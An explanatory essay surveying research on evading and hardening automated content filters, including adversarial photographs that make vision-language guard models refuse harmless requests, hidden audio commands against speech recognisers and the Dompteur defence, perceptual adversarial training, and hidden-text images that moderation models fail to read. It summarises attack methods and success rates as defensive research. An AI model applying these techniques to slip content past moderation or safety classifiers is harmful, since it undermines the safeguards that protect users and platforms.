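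The real evasive pages are more relevant to that question, because the commercial detector did rely on visual similarity. They came from the same hundred pages that NIST describes, and used tricks such as blurred logos and background patterns. People recognised them as phishing more often than ordinary phishing pages. This supports a weaker version of the argument, in which a phisher who evades a visual filter fools fewer people. However, the researchers did not have versions of these pages without the tricks, so the pages may have been poorer imitations for other reasons.

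Real victims would probably notice less than these participants, who had just read an introduction to phishing and knew to look for it. Participants who said they often visited a brand's website were worse at spotting imitations of it, perhaps because they were overconfident.

### When harmless content triggers the filter

A filter that blocks everything cannot be evaded. The argument does not rule out such a filter, because its premises cover only messages that the filter should block. In practice, M(x) must also differ from p whenever people find nothing forbidden in x.

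If one in every 1,000 pages that people visit is a phishing page, a detector with Involution's error rates would catch about 61 of the 100 phishing pages in every 100,000 visited. It would also flag nearly 4,000 legitimate pages, or about 65 false alarms for each phishing page it caught. A service could lower the detector's threshold for flagging a page to catch restyled logos, but this would interrupt people even more often.

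An opponent can also deliberately cause false alarms. Tramèr and colleagues made harmless page elements that visual ad-blockers mistook for ads, which a publisher could use to detect readers who block its ads. In another demonstration, one Facebook user's altered picture caused the blocker to hide a different user's ordinary post. The detector used the whole screenshot to locate ads, so a picture in one place could affect what it detected in another.

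Shi, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf*, described a similar attack on guard models, which check pictures and text before a vision-language model receives them. In their scenario, a competitor or vandal puts slightly altered photographs of pets and landscapes on public websites. When people download one and ask an AI service to edit or describe it, the service refuses, supposedly because the picture breaks its rules.

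The researchers altered everyday photographs to mislead four open guard models. An attacker can't know what people will ask about a picture, so the researchers tested the photographs with realistic requests that they had not used when making the changes. The guards rejected between 70% and 86% of the pairs of photograph and request, depending on the model, the set of photographs and the size of the change. An attacker could also choose which category of harm the guard reported. For example, Llama Guard 3 Vision classed 80.6% of one set as violent crime.

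Ordinary image processing gave only partial protection. Compression reduced one success rate from 78.4% to 71.2%, and smoothing reduced it to 61.4%. Shi and colleagues call the changes imperceptible based on example pictures and LPIPS, a software measure of visual similarity, but they report no test with viewers. Some of their changes were as large as those that people often spotted in the study by Zhao, Li and colleagues. Even if people noticed a faint texture in a picture of a dog, they might still share it, since few would suspect that the texture could get their request blocked.

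The attacker needs a full copy of the guard model, and photographs altered for one guard fooled the others less than 4% of the time. A service that runs a freely downloadable guard is therefore much more exposed than one that trained its own and kept it private.

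## Filters built to see and hear more like people

The altered pet photographs fooled guard models because the models reacted to patterns that most viewers would ignore. Slogans hidden in street scenes get past filters because the filters can't read them, although people can. A designer who wants a filter to perceive more as people do therefore aims to make it ignore what people can't perceive and recognize what they can.

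A filter can resist every invisible change yet miss every message hidden in broad shapes, or it can detect all such messages yet give wrong answers when faint noise is added.

### Discarding what people cannot hear

An attacker can hide noise in speech by keeping it below the masking threshold. Eisenhofer, Schönherr and colleagues (2021), in *DOMPTEUR*, describe a speech recogniser that discards such sound before transcribing a recording. Schönherr had earlier led the attack that hid sentences from listeners but not from Kaldi, and the group built Dompteur (French for "tamer") by modifying Kaldi. It took four steps:

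1. Estimate the masking threshold for every moment and frequency in the recording, using the hearing model from an audio compression standard.
2. Set every part of the recording at or below that threshold to zero.
3. Discard frequencies below 200 Hz and above 7,000 Hz, which contribute little to speech.
4. Train the recogniser again from the beginning on speech filtered in this way.

For the second step, let L(t, k) be the level of the recording at time t and frequency k, and θ(t, k) the masking threshold there. The program computes

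mask(t, k) = 0 if L(t, k) ≤ θ(t, k) + Φ, and 1 otherwise

and multiplies each part of the recording by its mask. Φ is a margin in decibels. With a margin of 0, the program removes only what a typical listener couldn't hear. With a margin of 12 dB, it also removes some sounds that people can hear.

Retraining matters because ordinary speech recognisers use sound that people can't hear. When Eisenhofer and colleagues gave filtered speech to an unmodified Kaldi, its word error rate rose from 5.90% to 8.74%, although the recordings should have sounded the same to people. After retraining, its error rate was 6.10% on filtered speech and 6.33% on unfiltered speech, so it had largely stopped relying on inaudible sound.

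### An attacker who knows about the filtering

The group first tried the original attack on Dompteur without adapting it. It never worked, because Dompteur discarded the noise that the attack had hidden below the threshold.

They then tested an adaptive attacker, who knew everything about the recogniser and took the filtering into account when designing the noise. The attacker tried to make Dompteur transcribe each of 50 short recordings as "send secret financial report", and could add any amount of noise. The table gives the number of successes and the average signal-to-noise ratio of the successful recordings. A negative ratio means the noise had more energy than the speech.

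| Recogniser | Successful attacks | Signal-to-noise ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified Kaldi, noise hidden by masking | 37 of 50 | 8.7 dB |
| Dompteur, no margin | 50 of 50 | 3.4 dB |
| Dompteur, 6 dB margin | 46 of 50 | −4.7 dB |
| Dompteur, 9 dB margin | 27 of 50 | −7.1 dB |
| Dompteur, 12 dB margin | 2 of 50 | −15.6 dB |
| Dompteur, 14 dB margin | 0 of 50 | none succeeded |

In the paper's best-known result, Dompteur forced the attacker to add 24.33 dB more noise on average, about 270 times as much energy. That figure is the difference between the first row and the 12 dB row, so it is an average over only two successful recordings. With no margin, every attack succeeded and the noise increased by only about 5 dB, though the attacker had to put it where people could hear it.

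So Dompteur prevented attacks only when it discarded sound that people can hear, which made it worse at transcribing ordinary speech. Its error rate was 5.55% with the frequency limits alone, 6.10% with masking and no margin, and 7.83% with a 14 dB margin, about 40% more errors than with the frequency limits alone. Even with that margin, Eisenhofer and colleagues caution that other recordings or new attack strategies might succeed.

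Narrowing the frequency range was less effective. When the filter kept only 300 to 3,000 Hz and applied no masking, 11 of 20 attacks still succeeded, and the attacker needed hardly any more noise than with a wider range.

The researchers recruited 355 online listeners to test whether people would notice the noise. Each listener heard six sets of recordings, two each of speech, music and birdsong. Each set contained the original, a deliberately noisy version and four successful attacks, one on Kaldi and three on versions of Dompteur. Listeners rated the sound quality of each recording from 0 to 100.

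Which version listeners heard accounted for about 77% of the variation in their ratings, and the researchers conclude that people can easily distinguish attacks on Dompteur from clean recordings and from attacks on Kaldi. The 77% figure is somewhat too high as a measure of Dompteur's effect, because it also includes the differences between the original and the deliberately noisy version. However, the researchers chose the cleanest attacks on the strongest version of Dompteur in the test, so typical attacks would have sounded worse.

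### Who hears the noise?

Eisenhofer and colleagues try to make attacks noticeable, which removes much of their practical value. They don't try to prevent every attack, since an attacker can always play the actual command aloud. Their approach helps when a voice assistant's owner is in the room and might react to a strange burst of noise, but not when the owner is out.

It helps even less against the fraudster who sends a voice message. The customers only need to understand the promise, and they may put up with a noisy recording. A moderator would probably find the noise suspicious, but may never hear a message that the filter has passed. The service could check for noise automatically, as some spam filters checked for obscured lettering, but many honest voice messages are recorded in noisy streets and cafés.

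Unlike the attacker in this experiment, the fraudster also doesn't need the recogniser to produce one particular sentence. Eisenhofer and colleagues say it is fairly easy to make a recogniser produce a wrong transcript of any kind, but they didn't test how well Dompteur resists this.

Retraining may help against the Kenansville attack, which leaves gaps in a recording's frequencies that ordinary recognisers have not been trained on. Dompteur was trained on recordings with many such gaps, so it might handle the attack better, but nobody has shown that it does.

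### Training on changes that people would not notice

Pictures have no equally simple threshold below which a filter can delete everything. Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, instead trained a classifier to give the same answer when a picture changes in ways that people would hardly notice. They measured the changes with LPIPS, the learned measure of visual similarity:

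d(x, x′) = the L2 distance between φ(x) and φ(x′)

Here φ(x) is the list of features that a neural network computes from picture x. For each training picture, a program searches for the altered version x′ that misleads the classifier most while the perceptual distance d(x, x′) stays within a set limit. The classifier then learns to label that version correctly, and the process repeats.

The group hoped this would protect against kinds of change the classifier had not seen in training, since earlier training methods mostly helped against the changes they used. They tested five kinds: two types of small pixel change, slight distortions of shape, colour changes, and changes to a picture's compressed form. A picture counted as correct only if the classifier still labelled it correctly under all five.

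| Training | Correct against all five |
|---|---|
| Against small L∞ changes | 0.5% |
| Against small L2 changes | 12.3% |
| Against small perceptual changes | 32.5% |

Perceptual training more than doubled the best earlier result without using any of the five attacks, but for two-thirds of the pictures, at least one attack still succeeded. The researchers also designed a stronger attack that used the perceptual distance, and it reduced the most robust classifier they studied to 2.4% accuracy. These tests are adaptive because the researchers had full knowledge of the classifiers, and the results are much less encouraging than the comparison in the table.

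*Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) later raised doubts about how widely the protection extends. It tested the same classifiers with an attack that limits the sum of all the changes to a picture, and accuracy fell to 0% for both the perceptually trained classifier and one trained against L2 changes. Changes found with the perceptual distance also had much the same pattern as those found with L2, which may explain why the two kinds of training protected against similar attacks.

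*R-LPIPS* made a version of LPIPS that is harder to fool, then used it to limit attacks on a perceptually trained classifier. The classifier had withstood attacks limited by ordinary LPIPS reasonably well, but it was highly vulnerable to attacks limited by the new version. Training a classifier with one measure of similarity may therefore not protect it against altered pictures that another measure rates as similar to the originals.

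In *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*, Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025) had more success by making the measure itself robust. They started with CLIP, a model that represents each picture as a list of numbers and gives similar lists to pictures with similar content. They retrained it to keep its list for a slightly altered picture close to the original CLIP's list for the unaltered one.

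In one test, people judged which of two pictures was more like a third. An ordinary CLIP model's choices matched theirs 85.1% of the time, but never when an attacker could change each colour value by up to 4/255. The retrained version's choices matched 91.1% of the time on unaltered pictures and 71.8% under attack. Robust classifiers usually do worse on unaltered pictures, but this model did better on them as well as under attack.

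Croce and colleagues also used the retrained model as a filter that recognises sexual or otherwise unsafe pictures by comparing them with labelled examples. It was right more than 90% of the time on unaltered pictures, about as often as the other filters tested. Under attacks of up to 8/255 meant to make the filter classify unsafe pictures as safe, it was right 75% of the time, while the others fell below 40%.

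This helps against an evader who has to keep the changes small. But when the audience accepts visible changes, the filter has to recognise anything people can still make out. The advertisers who disguised pornography on Chinese social networks covered, blurred and rotated their pictures, and none of these experiments shows that the filter would recognise the results.

### Hidden text from a real moderation service

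Most tests of hidden text use pictures made by researchers. In 2026, *When MLLMs miss what humans read* introduced SquintBench, a collection of 1,076 pictures from a working moderation service. Most are profile photos in which the broad shapes of a scene or portrait form website addresses, contact details or slogans. People can read the text directly, by squinting, or by looking at a smaller copy.

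Profile photos may suit this trick particularly well. Services often display them as thumbnails, which remove fine detail, so viewers may not need to squint. If a filter examines the full-size upload, the text is harder to see there than in the thumbnail that users see.

The researchers scored transcriptions by how many characters someone would have to add, remove or replace to correct them:

score = 100 × (1 − corrections ÷ length of the longer text)

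If the corrections amount to half the length or more, the score is 0. A transcription with one wrong character in ten scores 90, although one wrong character in a web address could send a customer to the wrong site.

Six people transcribed all the pictures and scored 98.6. Other people had supplied the correct answers, so a picture nobody could read was unlikely to enter the collection. The score therefore shows that people can read these messages, but it does not show that text hidden this way is always legible.

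The table gives the scores of four leading models on the original pictures and on two kinds of reduced copy.

| Model | Original | One-eighth of the width and height | 40 × 40 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 24.4 | 34.4 | 66.9 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 22.3 | 22.4 | 11.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18.2 | 27.9 | 44.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 8.3 | 8.1 | 6.3 |

Shrinking the pictures helped two of the models a lot but didn't help GPT-6 Astra, and the smallest copies lowered Claude's score. These results are much weaker than those on DecoyBench, where models read nearly every message in the small images. Language may be part of the reason, since nearly all the SquintBench pictures contain both Chinese characters and Latin letters, and on the originals Claude scored 33.5 for the letters but only 14.3 for the characters. Tu et al. (2026) point out that hidden characters need finer recognition than hidden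 animals or clothes, because small details distinguish, for example, a 6 from an 8. A copy small enough to remove the distracting texture may lose some of those details too.

The models also failed in different ways. GPT-6 Astra completely failed on 947 of the original pictures, and for 561 of them it returned a message that it couldn't read the text or view the image. A service could send pictures that produce this message to a moderator. Claude and Gemini each gave an empty answer for more than 400 pictures, and a filter would probably treat those pictures as having no text to check.

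### Why the models miss it

To find out where reading fails, the researchers examined Qwen3.5-9B, a fairly small open model that scored 26.5 on SquintBench. They trained very simple classifiers, called probes, on the numbers that its vision component computes from a picture. If a probe can tell from these numbers whether the picture contains text, they must hold that information, even if the model never mentions it.

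They generated 500 pairs of pictures that differed mainly in whether they contained hidden text. A probe would rank a picture with text above one without it 96% to 98% of the time. Probes for individual characters did much worse, reaching at most 72% for Chinese characters and 61% for Latin letters on the same kind of measure, where guessing gives 50%. The vision component had therefore detected the text but captured only weak information about its content.

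The researchers then tested whether the difficulty came from fine detail that interferes with the letters, too much visual data for the model to search, or poor contrast. Strong blurring raised the score from 29.2 to 67.0 with the amount of visual data held constant, so fine detail was a major cause. Increasing the contrast alone made almost no difference. The amount of data may also matter, but the researchers couldn't fully separate its effect from that of fine detail.

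### Teaching a model with a smaller picture

If fine detail makes an image hard for a model to read, a service can give the model a reduced copy alongside the original. This raised Qwen3.5-9B's score from 26.5 to 59.0 without any training, but it interfered with other tasks, lowering the model's score on questions about diagrams from 86.7 to 52.4.

The researchers' own method uses the reduced copy only during training. They made two copies of the model, a teacher and a student. The student transcribes the original picture. The teacher receives the original, the reduced copy and the correct answer. At each step of the student's transcription, the teacher calculates how likely each possible next piece of text is, and training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. After training, the student needs only the original picture.

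The correct answer identifies only the right character, while the teacher's probabilities also indicate which others would have been plausible. In tests, the student scored 41.8 when the teacher had only the correct answer, 54.7 when it had only the reduced copy, and 88.6 when it had both.

The table compares this with the other remedies, including two common ways of training a model.

| Method | SquintBench | Diagrams | Documents | Ordinary text reading, out of 1,000 |
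|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 26.5 | 86.7 | 95.9 | 879 |
| Reduced copy added | 59.0 | 52.4 | 95.4 | 834 |
| Training on correct answers | 72.5 | 85.5 | 64.7 | 722 |
| Training with rewards for accuracy | 73.6 | 82.1 | 92.3 | 728 |
| Training with a teacher | 88.6 | 85.3 | 93.0 | 833 |

Training with a teacher gave by far the best result on hidden text and reduced performance on other tasks less than most of the alternatives did. The loss in ordinary text reading could still matter to a moderation service, because most captions it checks are not hidden. The service could run both the original and retrained models, but that would take more computing power.

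For hidden text in still pictures, the weakness evidently isn't fundamental to how such models process images, since a small model learned to read most of the text without any change of design. Much of the improvement came from the vision component. Training only that component raised the score to 71.1, compared with 29.3 for training only the language component.

The ability transferred less well to other collections. The score rose from 1.8 to 44.6 on the 56 hidden-text pictures from the earlier SemVink test, and from 3.7 to 66.7 on AdvOCR, another set of difficult text. Two people who were allowed to squint recovered the text in only 35.7% of the SemVink pictures on average, so a low score on that test is not necessarily a failure to match human vision.

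The method also doesn't work on every model. It raised InternVL 3.5-8B's score from 12.1 to 73.4, but Ministral 3-3B's only from 6.9 to 12.5. Ordinary training on correct answers brought Ministral's score to 48.1. The Ministral teacher often failed to repeat the correct answer even when given it, so the student had little to learn from.

SquintBench contains only pictures with hidden text, so these scores don't measure how often the retrained model would find messages in harmless photographs. The researchers included more than 1,200 pictures without text in the training data to discourage such false alarms. A service would still need to measure them on its own uploads, where pictures with hidden text are presumably rare.

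### Choosing a correction for each illusion

Blurring or shrinking works for messages in broad shapes, but it won't straighten squeezed letters or remove stripes that cover a word. *Seeing beyond the pixels*, the technology consultancy Thoughtworks' account of its own research, describes Illusion-Guard, a system that chooses among six corrections. A small classifier first predicts which kind of illusion a picture contains, and a program applies the matching correction. To remove stripes, for example, the program finds the frequency at which they repeat and filters it out. A vision-language model then describes the revealed letters and outputs what they spell.

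The company tested the system on safe and unsafe pictures from its own collection of more than 9,000. For comparison, it trained four ordinary vision-language models on the same collection. For each kind of illusion, the table gives the share of pictures that the system and the best of the four models each classified correctly.

| How the picture hides text | Illusion-Guard | Best trained model |
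|---|---|---|
| In broad shapes | 92.1% | 58.3% |
| In broad shapes under sharp detail | 87.1% | 60.8% |
| By squeezing the letters | 96.3% | 57.5% |
| Under a transparent layer | 97.9% | 100% |
| Behind stripes | 89.6% | 98.3% |
| With partial outlines | 75.4% | 93.3% |

Illusion-Guard was much better on three kinds of illusion and worse on the other three. Its results average 89.7%, but the company also reports an average of 91.46% without explaining the difference. No research paper on the system appears to be available, so outsiders can do little to check either figure.

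Thoughtworks concludes that training cannot replace visual correction. The SquintBench results suggest otherwise, since even ordinary training on correct answers scored 72.5, compared with 59.0 for adding a reduced copy. The findings may differ because the training changed different parts of the model. In the SquintBench experiments, training on correct answers without changing the vision component left the score at 27.3. Thoughtworks doesn't report whether it changed that component, but if it didn't, its models would have had little chance of learning to recognize the letters.

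Choosing a single correction also makes the system depend on the classifier being right. If it misclassifies squeezed letters as a transparent layer, the model receives a picture that is no easier to read. *Now You See the Hate* (2026) describes a method that instead produces many views of each picture and learns which ones to rely on. The method compares these views with similar views of candidate hidden messages, so it seems best suited to known slogans and symbols. A fraudster's new phone number would not be among the candidates, though the paper reports that the same views also help models answer questions about other hidden content.

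### Disguises made after the defence

Neither the SquintBench researchers nor Thoughtworks reports testing an adaptive attacker, so their results show how well the defences handle pictures made by people who didn't know about those defences. The SquintBench pictures are at least real attempts at evasion, but their makers were trying to get past an earlier filter.

With no margin, Dompteur stopped every attack designed without regard to its filtering, but none designed to account for it. The hidden-text defences may resist such attacks better, because an evader has to keep the message legible to people while misleading the model. But nobody has measured how much harder this makes evasion.

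The consultancy acknowledges that its corrections may fail on new kinds of illusion or on combinations of known ones. The retrained SquintBench model doesn't depend on a list of corrections, but it learned mainly from pictures in which broad shapes form the text. The researchers didn't test it on the cut Chinese characters, which hide their message in a different way and which people could read but earlier models couldn't. Attackers could also use small pixel changes, which mislead many vision-language models. Learning to read hidden text gives a model no obvious protection against these changes.

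An evader could also make the hidden letters fainter. The SquintBench researchers varied the letters' strength in 200 generated scenes and found that retraining the model helped when the letters were partly recoverable. When most of the strokes had disappeared, the retrained model showed no statistically clear improvement over the original. The researchers didn't measure how well people could read the same faint letters, so it's unclear whether an evader could exploit this.
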